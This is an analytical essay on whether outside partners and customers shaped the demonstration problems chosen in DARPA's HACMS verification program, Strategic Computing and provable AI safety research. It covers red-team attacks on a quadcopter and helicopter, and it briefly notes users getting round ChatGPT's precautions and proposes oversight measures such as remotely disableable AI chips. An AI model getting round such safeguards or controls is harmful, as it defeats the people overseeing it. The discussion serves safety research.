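# Transition customers and the choice of demonstration problems in defense verification and provable AI safety research

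## What a transition customer is and what a demonstration is meant to show

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a stated property. Defense agencies, above all in the United States, have long funded research on it, and their programs have usually tested the methods on a system, such as an aircraft, that a military or industrial partner supplied. More recently, other researchers have set out to apply proof to artificial intelligence, hoping for assurances that testing cannot give. They usually have a funder but seldom have an outside organization that lends them a system or plans to use what they build.

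The difference matters when a research program chooses its demonstration domain, the kind of system on which it will show that its method works. The choice is a bet on transfer, the degree to which success on the demonstration predicts success on a different target. An engineer may learn a good deal about other thermostats from a proof about one, but almost nothing about a power station.

### Proofs and specifications

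A program that returns the absolute value of a whole number gives 5 for both 5 and −5. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes next to the code what must be true whenever the program returns. This is the specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. In *Software Specification*, course notes from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the specification for absolute value is a single line requiring that the result is never negative. The code reverses the sign of a negative input and returns any other input unchanged, and Dafny proves that the result meets the specification. The proof covers every whole number, whereas a test, according to the course sheet *Setup & Installation*, covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

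The one-line specification is too weak, so Dafny would also accept a program that returned 0 for every input. Lecture slides from the University of Porto add two lines requiring that an input of zero or more come back unchanged and that a negative input come back with its sign reversed. Only a correct program can satisfy both, and together they make the original line redundant. The official Dafny guide says the proof establishes that the code matches the annotations, with the caveat "assuming they are correct, of course!"

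Everyone agrees on what an absolute value is, but the people who know which properties matter for a flight computer or a medical device are often the ones who operate and repair it. A researcher without access to them may end up proving whatever is easiest to write down. This is the main reason to think that outside organizations could affect the quality of verification research as well as its eventual use.

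### How a DARPA program works

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the best-known American defense program of this kind, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026. It runs no laboratories and spends the money mainly on contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), companies performed about two-thirds of the agency's research in fiscal year 2019 and universities about 17 percent.

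A single program manager shapes each DARPA program. DARPA has about 100 of these managers, hires them for three to five years, and gives them more freedom than most federal research managers have. They design the program, choose the research teams without having to use peer review, and can stop a project that is going badly. They still need their superiors' approval. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) reproduces the questions managers must answer to get it, which George Heilmeier drew up as director in the 1970s. The manager has to explain the aim without jargon, say who would care if the program succeeded, estimate cost and duration, and name the "mid-term and final 'exams'" that will check for success. DARPA typically funds an idea for three to five years, often in phases, and measures it against milestones the manager set beforehand.

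The defense budget sorts research into numbered stages, and nearly all of DARPA's funds go to the first three: basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency does not fund the next two stages, in which engineers turn a promising technology into a full prototype and then into a product. DARPA also has no procurement budget for equipping the forces. Another organization therefore has to pay for transition, the move of a technology from a research program into use by an organization outside it.

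A transition customer may not have budgeted for a technology by the time it is ready, because the armed services plan their spending years ahead. John Murphy, a DARPA liaison officer, told Defense Media Network that when the agency is about to prove a technology and looks for a service to budget for it, the service settled its budget two to four years earlier. DARPA describes more than one route to military use. A technology can become a "program of record", an established acquisition program with its own line in a service's budget, or it can go to the civilian market first and reach the military later.

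### What a demonstration is for

Under these arrangements, a demonstration serves both to show the program manager whether the idea works and to persuade people who control other budgets. DARPA's *For Government and Military* described an office that helped plan demonstrations and field trials "to promote adoption by the warfighter."

Stealth aircraft are the standard example. By the summer of 1975 two companies, Lockheed and Northrop, had credible designs for an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Cheney and Van Atta recount that Heilmeier and two colleagues decided that only a full-scale flight demonstration would make the results convincing. Heilmeier also refused to go ahead without the backing of the Air Force, which saw limited value in a stealthy strike aircraft and had other priorities. The Air Force eventually agreed, on condition that the money would not come out of its existing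 programs, especially the F-16 fighter. The resulting prototype, Have Blue, led to the F-117A.

The demonstration that persuaded the Air Force was also good evidence about the target, because a flying prototype that radar can barely detect is close to a stealth aircraft in service. In other fields, a demonstration can be persuasive without being good evidence. For example, a proof about a small, tidy system can impress an audience but support few conclusions about a large, untidy one. Much of the disagreement about safety research concerns how often this happens and whether an outside organization would prevent it.

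### What an outside organization can contribute

Outside organizations can supply a research program with a real system to work on, requirements, money, and adoption of the result. In the Navy's Future Naval Capabilities (FNC) program, these came from different groups, though people often speak of "having a customer" as if they came together. The U.S. Navy's *2017 FNC Guidebook* (2017) describes how the work was divided before the Navy restructured the program for fiscal year 2019. Sailors and Marines, the eventual users, helped to define the requirements. Offices called resource sponsors planned the money for putting a finished technology to use. Acquisition offices, which manage the ships, aircraft and weapons, were responsible for building the technology into those systems and fielding it.

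A real system from a transition customer limits the researchers' choice of problem, since they must cope with old code, awkward interfaces and a size they did not pick. The customer's requirements give them a basis for writing specifications. Funding for later use suggests that somebody has weighed the result against other ways to spend the money. Adoption exposes the result to years of maintenance and to users who had no part in designing it. A program can have any of these without the rest. For example, a manufacturer may lend a vehicle and two engineers for a summer without ever intending to install what the researchers produce.

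A transition partner is an outside organization that supplies a system, requirements or engineers to a research program, whether or not it has committed to adopting the result. A transition customer has committed money or a fielded system to using the result. The manufacturer that lent the vehicle is a partner, and it would become a customer if it set aside funds to install the verified software in the vehicles it sells.

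Official usage is looser. DARPA calls the organizations that lead implementation "transition partners", and the U.S. Navy used the term for offices that signed agreements to take over a product, so many of the "partners" in government documents are customers in the sense used here. In a study of DARPA's transitions, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies uses a still broader term, the agency's "military customer base".

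Transition customers also vary in how committed they are. Every product in the Navy program needed a signed agreement, renewed each year, that set out how the parties would judge success, what the transition would cost and who would pay. Funds for the transition had to be available before the last year of research, and the Navy could terminate a product that lacked an agreement. Yet the guidebook describes these agreements as good-faith statements of intent, without legal force. The readiness checklist in *TMaF Overview* (2025), by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, has separate entries for a signed transition agreement, committed transition funding and a validated requirement. Separating the first two makes sense because signing an agreement is much easier than committing money. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, has likewise treated military users' commitments to fund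 a technology in later years as a sign that it is likely to reach them.

A funder pays for research to be done, while a customer pays to use the results. DARPA is a funder, as are the government agencies and charities that support AI safety research. One organization can be both, as when a company pays its own laboratory for a tool its engineers need, but in AI safety the funder and the customer are usually different.

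### Provable AI safety

Provable AI safety research aims to back claims about the safety of AI systems, or of what they produce, with mathematical proof or quantified bounds. The most cited statement of its aims is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). David Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the Safeguarded AI programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues against relying on tests alone, because red teams, the testers whom developers hire to check a system's claimed protections by attacking it, can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

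The proposed alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In one example, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help make pathogens, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier must show that the risk from any accepted sequence stays below a set bound. The certificate need not be an absolute proof. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. It treats only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

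The guarantee is relative to the world model, so it weakens if the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps. Engineers can write accurate world models by hand for an aircraft controller. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may be impossible for systems that deal directly with people or the economy, and they look to machine learning to help build those models.

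### Three meanings of "generalizes to frontier AI"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers who say that a demonstration "generalizes to frontier AI" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

The most ambitious claim a demonstration can support is that the proof method applies to the model's own behavior. A frontier model is a learned component, meaning its behavior comes from training rather than written code. Computer scientists already have algorithms that prove properties of some neural networks, but applying them to a frontier model would require handling far larger networks and specifying the property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so the specification would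 need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid only advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which is difficult for opaque models.

A more modest claim concerns the software and hardware around the model. The same paper suggests data centers that provably keep unauthorized programs from using their processors, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a set location or that an operator can switch off remotely. Such proofs need not cover the model's internals, so its size hardly matters. Experience with verified military software bears more directly on this claim than on the other two. These protections can restrict what a model reaches, but they cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, and attackers have broken some formally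 verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

The remaining claim is about the workflow. An AI model writes code, or translates old code into a safer language, and also writes a proof that the result meets its specification. A separate program then checks the proof. The checker can be a few hundred lines long and does not depend on the model's honesty or competence. As models improve, the same procedure should handle harder tasks at lower cost. Such a demonstration can be excellent evidence about how engineers will build reliable software in a few years, but it is not evidence about whether a frontier model will behave well in conversation. It also has the same weakness as the absolute-value example, since a model given a poor specification may well return the equivalent of a program that always answers 0.

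### The two questions and the four positions

Did outside partners improve the choice of problems in defense verification programs? Do safety researchers without such partners tend to choose demonstrations that persuade funders but reveal little about frontier AI?

Some argue that transition customers kept defense verification researchers from choosing convenient problems, because the researchers had to deal with real systems and users' requirements. Others argue that customers narrow research to what they already want, and that DARPA succeeded by keeping them at a distance. In AI safety, critics argue that researchers without a customer drift toward problems that impress grantmakers. Defenders of provable AI safety answer that the field doesn't need a defense-style customer, because it has other checks on which problems researchers choose and its most important users may not exist yet.

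## The case that outside partners disciplined defense verification

The best evidence that partners kept defense researchers from choosing convenient problems comes from DARPA's HACMS program, which ran from 2012 to 2017. In 2011, security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found four ways to replace all the software in an ordinary car without touching it, one of which used a doctored song on a CD. DARPA sought a "clean-slate" method in which engineers would generate vehicle software from formal specifications, according to its call for proposals, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, described the goal as secure software for military unmanned vehicles, which industry could later use commercially.

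### An open quadcopter and a closed helicopter

HACMS researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program*. Kathleen Fisher managed the program. One vehicle in each pair was open to every researcher. The other, called the "transition" vehicle, belonged to a company or came with other restrictions, and only researchers with an organizational link to it had access. The Air Team's open vehicle was a hobbyist's quadcopter, and its transition vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but normally carries a safety pilot who can override the computers.

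Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the Air Team. Galois, a software company, designed programming languages for it, and the University of Minnesota worked on tools for modeling whole systems. The Australian research group Data61 supplied seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Boeing's title was "Military Vehicle Expert". According to the team's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), Boeing's role was to show that the tools worked on military systems, to show that people other than their inventors could use them, and to make a first assessment of how readily they would transition.

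The researchers developed each tool and tried it on the quadcopter, then passed it to Boeing engineers, who applied it to the helicopter. The program had three 18-month phases, and at the end of each the Air Team had to give working vehicles to a red team. The red team checked whether an attacker could break in and whether the vehicles still did their job, since a vehicle that ignores every message is hard to hack but useless.

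Boeing also influenced what the researchers worked on by giving them several sets of "challenge problems", which Rockwell Collins describes as a way to guide the research by "the needs of militarily relevant embedded vehicle systems". Some applied to any military vehicle, such as ensuring it carries out only authorized commands. Others came from the helicopter, such as limiting what each ground station may tell it to do. Boeing supplied a shareable model of the helicopter's architecture and an outline of its authorization rules, so researchers who could not see the code could still work on its problems.

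In Phase 2 the team rebuilt the quadcopter to resemble the helicopter. They added a second computer, which separated flight control from communication with the ground, and an unverified camera program running on Linux. Fisher and colleagues justify the camera program by observing that "rarely will designers be able to replace 100% of the software on a system". Researchers choosing their own problem would have little reason to add unverified software to a vehicle they are trying to prove secure, so the camera program is the clearest sign in the program that a partner affected the choice of problem. It also made the problem harder and more realistic.

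### What the team proved

One of the proofs concerned who may command the helicopter. The Little Bird follows a NATO standard, STANAG 4586, that defines five levels of control for ground stations. A station at level 2 may receive data directly from the aircraft but may not control it. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 covers navigation except for launch and recovery, which require level 5. The helicopter must refuse commands from a station whose level is too low.

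The engineers described the software on the mission computer, which handles communication with the ground, as a set of connected parts instead of trying to analyze all of the code at once. Each part had a contract stating what it could assume about its inputs and what it guaranteed about its outputs. For example, one part forwards a message only if the message decrypts properly and passes authentication. A tool called AGREE then tried to prove that the contracts together implied a property of the whole system, and produced a counterexample if they did not. One property for the Little Bird was that the software that passes instructions to the flight computer receives a navigation command only when the current level of control is 4. Boeing supplied the requirements behind these properties. Researchers without a partner may lack this kind of help with specifications.

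The proof depends on the contracts. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that each part's contract needs its own evidence, which may come from testing instead of proof. The engineers also made simplifying assumptions to keep the analysis manageable, such as that the program's threads never interrupt one another and that the code packs and unpacks messages correctly.

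The team wrote the parts themselves in Ivory, a language that Galois designed to prevent common memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. Fisher and colleagues state that the Air Team proved that the quadcopter at the end of Phase 1 was free of memory errors, would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and would eventually deliver any proper message it received to the motor controller. An enemy could still jam the radio.

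Rockwell Collins is more cautious about the memory errors. Its engineers believed that Ivory always produces memory-safe code, but a formal proof was "work-in-progress" at the end of the program. The quadcopter's code also contained about 2,500 automatic checks for faults such as division by zero, and the team still hoped to prove that these would never fail.

The helicopter ran verified software alongside unverified software. The table describes its main parts at the end of Phase 3, based on reports by Rockwell Collins and by Cofer and colleagues.

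| Part of the helicopter's software | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Operating system of the mission computer | Replaced Linux with seL4, which has a machine-checked proof |
| Mission software for flight | Rewrote it in Ivory |
| Mission software for the camera, and the data recorder | Kept most of the old code, inside Linux partitions that seL4 isolates |
| Operating system of the flight computer | Used VxWorks, a commercial product without such a proof |
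| Outer control loop and input/output code | Rewrote both in Ivory |
| Inner control loop | Kept the old C code |
| Check on whether the helicopter is on the ground | Generated new code by verified steps, but ran it only in simulation |
| Trusted Build, the tool that assembles the software | Verified the communication code for seL4, but not most of the tool |

The team kept the new ground check off the aircraft because the helicopter can lose control if the check gives the wrong answer. The engineers did not want to demonstrate a corrupted version near the ground, even with a pilot on board.

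### The attacks

Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, led the red team, together with the security firm Assured Information Security and Oxford University. Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017) describes the team's role as "the voice of the offense". The team had the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each assessment. The rules excluded attacks that needed physical access to a vehicle, because remote attacks can hit many vehicles at once. The program also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

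The red team first attacked the original vehicles. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, Boeing's engineers were confident that their helicopter was immune to cyberattack, but Cofer and colleagues report that the red team compromised it within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in components from other suppliers. Keller (2019), in *Cyber-defense software in the real world*, writes that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

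After Phase 1 the red team spent six weeks on the rebuilt quadcopter and could not break in. In Phase 2 it tried to break into both vehicles remotely and failed. The program then gave the attackers administrator privileges inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. They could wreck the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. They repeated the attack from on board the quadcopter while it was flying, with the same result.

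The Air Team staged a similar attack on the quadcopter in April 2017. In a version with a security hole, the attackers read memory outside the camera's partition, replaced the encryption keys, and landed the quadcopter in simulated enemy territory. In the verified version, they saw only blank memory. They then overloaded the partition until Linux crashed, but the operator kept control of the quadcopter and restarted the camera within seconds.

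The helicopter's final demonstration took place on February 9, 2017, at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. In one attack, the red team replaced the USB drive that normally records data with a tiny computer that acted as a keyboard and repeatedly typed commands to fold the camera away. This disabled the camera when the helicopter ran the old software, but with the new software the commands could not get beyond the data recorder's partition.

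The other attack simulated a camera that had been tampered with before delivery. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at, and the altered software reported a point outside the permitted area. The geofence, a component that checks the aircraft's position against a boundary, made the helicopter hover before it crossed that boundary.

These flights are weaker evidence than the six-week assessments, in which the attackers chose their own methods. For the flights, engineers designed the attacks to illustrate protections they had already built, and Boeing wrote the camera attack itself.

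The red team's final verdict, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, was that the verified components showed no "memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises". Draper Laboratory nevertheless reports that vulnerabilities remained in the finished vehicles. One air vehicle violated its geofence. A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because the specification poorly modeled how fast it could slow down. Communications also had weaknesses, most of which the program had ruled out of scope early on, and some users had misunderstood which guarantees the tools provided.

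The problem with the absolute-value program also occurred on real vehicles, in the geofence and braking failures. Fisher and colleagues say the team had proved the helicopter's geofencing software functionally correct. Draper does not identify the air vehicle that crossed its boundary, but it attributes the violation to a specification that did not match what people intuitively wanted. Access to a partner's experts should help most with errors of this kind, but here it did not prevent them, and the red team found them.

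DARPA still claims the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". This is fair if it means nobody has broken the isolation between partitions, but it leaves out what the red team found at the end.

### Decisions that the helicopter forced

When the program began, the Little Bird helicopter's mission software was about 87,000 lines of C++. The call had asked for software written from scratch, and the team eventually did this for all of the quadcopter's software. For the helicopter, Boeing's engineers decided to "adapt the existing software to Ivory" instead of designing a new system. They first had to simplify the old code so that it resembled what Ivory allows, for example by giving data structures a fixed size.

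They also split the mission software into a flight part and a camera part, rewrote the flight part, and left most of the camera part as it was. Rockwell Collins says they did this "both for pedagogical reasons and due to resource constraints". The old code was useful for teaching because it gave the red team a place to launch attacks from. Fisher calls the approach a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, she writes, "Critically, not all of the software had to be re-built." June Andronick, one of seL4's developers, likewise recalls working with companies "to retrofit their existing systems into secure architectures" (Andronick 2019).

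Some constraints came from the hardware. The mission computer's processor was too old for seL4 to isolate Linux on it, so Boeing replaced it. The flight computer kept running VxWorks because it used a PowerPC chip, which seL4 did not support. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, because the mission computer sits between the flight computer and the outside world. The engineers put a small authentication module between the ground station and its radio to avoid changing the station's software.

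The retrofit also required the engineers to settle the architecture before rewriting components. In Phase 1 they modeled how the helicopter's parts connected and placed seL4 underneath the old software, which otherwise stayed the same. They later divided that software into partitions and replaced the critical parts. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the verified kernel guarantees that subsystems stay separate, and the architecture uses that separation to enforce security. An owner of old equipment can therefore improve it in stages.

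The helicopter was one reason for these decisions, but the team also had a general argument for starting with the architecture: security is a property of a whole system, and proofs about separate parts are easier to manage. The quadcopter had old code as well. Galois could not rewrite all of the quadcopter's open-source software in 18 months, and Rockwell Collins calls what remained "arguably a root cause of many of the problems" in the early work. Researchers can therefore learn from a messy open-source project some of what they would learn from a company's system. But the team was able to rewrite the quadcopter's old code, and did so in Phase 2, whereas it had to work around the old code on the helicopter.

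### What the partner added to seL4 and CompCert

A skeptic could reply that the hardest proof came first and owed nothing to Boeing. seL4 existed before HACMS, as did CompCert, a C compiler proven to produce output that behaves the same way as the source program. Fisher and colleagues say the two were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program because they showed it had some chance of succeeding.

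seL4 and CompCert were both large achievements. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and roughly 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers estimate that design and implementation took two person-years and the proof eleven, on top of nine spent on tools and methods. The verified kernel was slightly slower than an unverified one of the same family, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206 on the standard test of sending a message between programs. CompCert, with its proof, comes to about 42,000 lines and took three person-years. John Regehr's group found 325 bugs by testing C compilers with random programs. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, the group had found no errors in CompCert's verified middle section of the kind it found in every other compiler.

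seL4 deserves most of the credit for the red team's failure to escape from the Linux partition. Its developers had already proved that it could keep partitions apart, a problem Boeing did not choose. CompCert contributed less directly to the helicopter, since the Ivory code went through an ordinary C compiler.

The partner added the separate problem of using a verified kernel to protect a large system that is too expensive to rewrite. The seL4 proofs did not solve this problem. Someone had to decide which software belonged in which partition, get old programs to run there, and show that the aircraft still flew properly. In the July 2015 flight test, held 18 months ahead of schedule, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

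Boeing's engineers also found faults that the tools' inventors had reason to overlook. In one case, two programs that generate code defined the same storage area differently, as 300 bytes long in one and 67 in the other. When a function cleared the area, it wrote far past the end and crashed the program. Ivory is designed to prevent this kind of error, but its guarantees stopped at the boundary with the other tool.

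Using the tools also exposed problems that a security proof would not have revealed. One appeared only when the engineers worked on the flight computer, which had larger blocks of code than they had converted before. Ivory's processing time grew disproportionately with the size of the code, and rebuilding the whole system could take more than 20 minutes. The engineers also reported that debugging was hard, because tools had generated much of the code, and that Ivory lacked basic libraries. Rockwell Collins adds that industry would need documentation, training and certification support before it could adopt the tools.

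It is less clear how independently Boeing worked. Cofer and colleagues write that its engineers made all the changes to the helicopter "with some support" from the researchers. Rockwell Collins calls that support "unstinting" and says that Galois helped write two of the security components and Carnegie Mellon University helped with the ground check. The program showed that engineers at a defense company could use the tools with the inventors' help, but not that they could use them without it.

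The partner's value is also hard to separate from the red team's. DARPA designed the program to include both, and the attackers provided much of the pressure that people credit to Boeing. They showed that the helicopter was insecure, which led the team to add authentication, and they exposed the weak specifications at the end. No parallel program had a red team without an industrial partner, but the open quadcopter provides a rough comparison. It withstood six weeks of attack in Phase 1, before the team rebuilt it to resemble the helicopter. The partner's effect is more visible in which problems the team worked on than in whether it could solve them.

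### What Boeing and the armed services undertook

Boeing, part of a team funded by DARPA, provided the helicopter, wrote the challenge problems, assigned engineers and ran the flights. The engineers came from both its defense business and its research division, which made the test of the tools more realistic. Published accounts of the program do not mention any commitment by Boeing to install the software in aircraft it sells.

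The Little Bird was also a convenient aircraft to lend. Boeing owned it, had used it as a test bed for unmanned flight since 2004, and flew it under an experimental license from the Federal Aviation Administration. DARPA describes it as a proxy for the version that U.S. special operations forces use, so no military unit depended on the aircraft in the tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory was not buying anything, but it still had to approve the flight. Boeing began working with the laboratory on approval in November 2014 and received it on July 20, 2015, four days before the formal demonstration.

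Boeing was a transition partner, not a transition customer, although HACMS called Boeing's helicopter the transition vehicle. If Boeing improved the choice of problems, a program can gain that benefit without a transition customer.

DARPA looked for customers in the final phase. Researchers did studies with military programs for small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles drive themselves, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS tools could help, and some included a demonstration on part of the system. The U.S. Army's vehicle research center, TARDEC, also took part in the program, and Andronick describes work on an autonomous Army truck. These projects showed that the methods could be applied beyond the quadcopter and the Little Bird.

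The partnerships did not establish that any military service had agreed to buy the results. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017 of a "hope" that military agencies would start requiring proofs of correctness in their contracts, which would give companies a reason to acquire the skills. The John McCain National Defense Authorization Act directed the Department of Defense to study tools from HACMS and similar programs. A study can lead to a requirement, but it does not provide money to meet one. This evidence does not settle whether the technology later found committed users.

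DARPA continued to work with industry in two later verification programs. In Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, applied its tools to software for the Army's in-service Chinook helicopter. Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) addresses a difficulty that Boeing's engineers encountered in HACMS. It aims to let software developers who are not experts in formal methods produce and maintain verified code as part of their normal work.

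## The case that customers narrow research and that DARPA worked by keeping them at a distance

Boeing's part in HACMS can also be read as support for the view that DARPA succeeds because it is free to work on things its customers do not yet want. Boeing lent a helicopter and engineers without promising to buy anything, and DARPA could pursue the method before any armed service had agreed to pay for it. Customers know the equipment they have, so research done to satisfy them may improve that equipment a little without exploring larger possibilities.

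### Work that fits nobody's mission

DARPA's founders intended it to have this freedom. Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, said in 1957 that he wanted an agency to take on important work that others would neglect because it "does not fit somebody's mission." The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) quotes him to remind readers that transition is only one of the agency's jobs. The study, which DARPA paid for, judged the agency's transition record impressive but found that its mission makes transition harder, because solutions to national problems are generally harder to develop and hand over than solutions for a single customer, and radical innovations are often hard to deliver. An agency that cared only about transition would therefore pick smaller problems with one obvious buyer.

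DARPA gave its computing researchers a great deal of freedom. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how its Information Processing Techniques Office, which funded the ARPANET, backed whatever technology looked best for the country and the military. The office assumed that military uses would follow if the technology was good.

The stealth aircraft also began outside the service that eventually flew it. Cheney and Van Atta trace the idea to Chuck Myers, who worked for the Pentagon's director of research and suggested it to a DARPA manager in 1974. The research director, Malcolm Currie, had grown dissatisfied with the innovation he saw in military research and sent a memo inviting radical proposals. When DARPA asked aircraft companies for ideas, most offered slight improvements, far less than it wanted. Currie then had to negotiate the support of the Air Force, which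 probably would not have chosen this problem on its own. But DARPA's director insisted on that support, so he evidently did not think the agency could ignore a customer altogether.

Keeping customers at a distance can also leave DARPA to fund more of the development itself. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA had to carry stealth through to a prototype because it could not persuade the services to take over earlier. Robert Cooper, who became director in 1981, complained that the services and private companies left DARPA to pay for expensive development until all the risk was gone.

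### GAO's three recommendations

In November 2015 GAO reported that DARPA concentrates on radically innovative technology and "relegates technology transition to a secondary priority." According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), the auditors wrote that DARPA programs "generally seek to prove the art of 'what is possible'" and do not usually refine or produce equipment for troops. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reports that GAO also found that DARPA "does not fully subscribe" to the view that transition is a natural extension of innovation and does not detract from it.

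GAO found that DARPA's leaders left transition to the program managers, gave them little training in it, and did not regularly examine their transition strategies at program reviews. DARPA also stayed out of most Defense Department programs meant to help with transition, because it found their requirements hard to meet within projects of three to five years. Its records were so inconsistent that GAO could not reliably report how well the 150 programs completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 had done.

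GAO saw these as faults and recommended three changes. The Defense Department declined to make any of them:

- GAO wanted DARPA to assess transition strategies at the milestone reviews where it already checks scientific progress. The department replied that the director took part in discussions of transition throughout a program's life, and that an office set up to help program managers with transition also tracked the results.
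- GAO wanted more required training for program managers. The department preferred training tailored to each program, partly because managers stay for such a short time.
- GAO wanted DARPA to publish more technical data from completed programs through its Open Catalog and other government repositories. The department would not make use of them mandatory, and described the catalog as experimental.

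In 2018 a DARPA representative confirmed that the agency planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

Neither GAO nor the department claimed that distance from customers made DARPA successful. The department argued that DARPA already attends to transition and that uniform rules would suit it badly, but not that closer attention to customers would damage the research. GAO found that military or commercial demand was among the most important factors in the successful transitions it examined. A program that DARPA deliberately organized around promised military uses is better evidence of how such promises affect research.

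### The promise of a land vehicle

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993 to produce machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who headed the Information Processing Techniques Office, conceived the program. He wanted to advance microelectronics, computer architecture and artificial intelligence together, and to let the results show which uses were feasible. Cooper believed politicians and generals would not pay for a "technology base" unless they knew what it would do for them.

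Cooper prevailed, and the plan published in October 1983 centered on three military systems. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise pilots in the cockpit, and the Navy software to help commanders manage a battle. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes these systems as "intended to appeal to the military services." Under the plan, the applications would determine what the intelligent software had to do, the software would determine the design of the computers, and the computers would determine the chips.

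The Army had not asked for the land vehicle. Kahn first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had simple controls and no obstacles to avoid, but the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation. DARPA therefore turned to land, where the problem was much harder. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who defined the applications, wanted a walking machine until colleagues convinced him that legs would add engineering problems but little performance.

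The plan called for a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers per hour, find its way by landmarks, inspect a target and report back. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while existing computers managed 30 to 40 million. Kelly asked experts in computer vision what milestones would be reasonable and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them." The experts objected, and Kelly settled for a schedule that he thought too easy and they thought too hard. He intended the pressure to drive the research.

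### How the schedule shaped the research

In August 1984 DARPA awarded the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. Such large contracts did not always attract deep technical thought. Shapiro, in *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, recalls that a company called him in at the last minute to improve its proposal for the project. The 300-page document covered the problem, the company's capabilities and its management plan, but omitted the technical approach. This is one participant's story about one bid, and it does not show how DARPA chose among bids.

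A separate program, SCVision, paid universities and companies to invent the vision software that the vehicle would eventually use. Contracting took so long that these researchers started after the company building the vehicle. Two of them, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not receive contracts until August 1985, after Martin Marietta had given its first public demonstration. DARPA had added that demonstration to the schedule in late 1984, and Roland and Shiman suggest it may have done so to coincide with budget hearings in Congress.

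The demonstration took place near Denver in May 1985. The vehicle had to follow about a kilometer of paved road, and could drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. It covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, slower than a person walks. DARPA claimed this was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. Martin Marietta had bought most of the components off the shelf, which was a sensible way to meet the deadline but made the vehicle a poor test of the new technology DARPA was funding.

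More demonstrations followed, and DARPA added an annual review at which the company had to show what it was preparing next. Roland and Shiman call their account of this period "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". They describe several ways in which the schedule affected the research:

- **Narrow solutions.** The vehicle's road-following software struggled with shadows, low sun and dirt on the pavement. One version treated the ground as perfectly flat, which made it fast but inaccurate. A version for hills could not handle curves, and another that could handle them ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. An observer from a support contractor worried that the pressure to perform was encouraging Martin Marietta to use the flat-ground version. Another company's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.
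- **Speed.** The milestones rewarded driving faster, so Martin Marietta neglected research best done at low speed, such as how to divide an image into meaningful regions.
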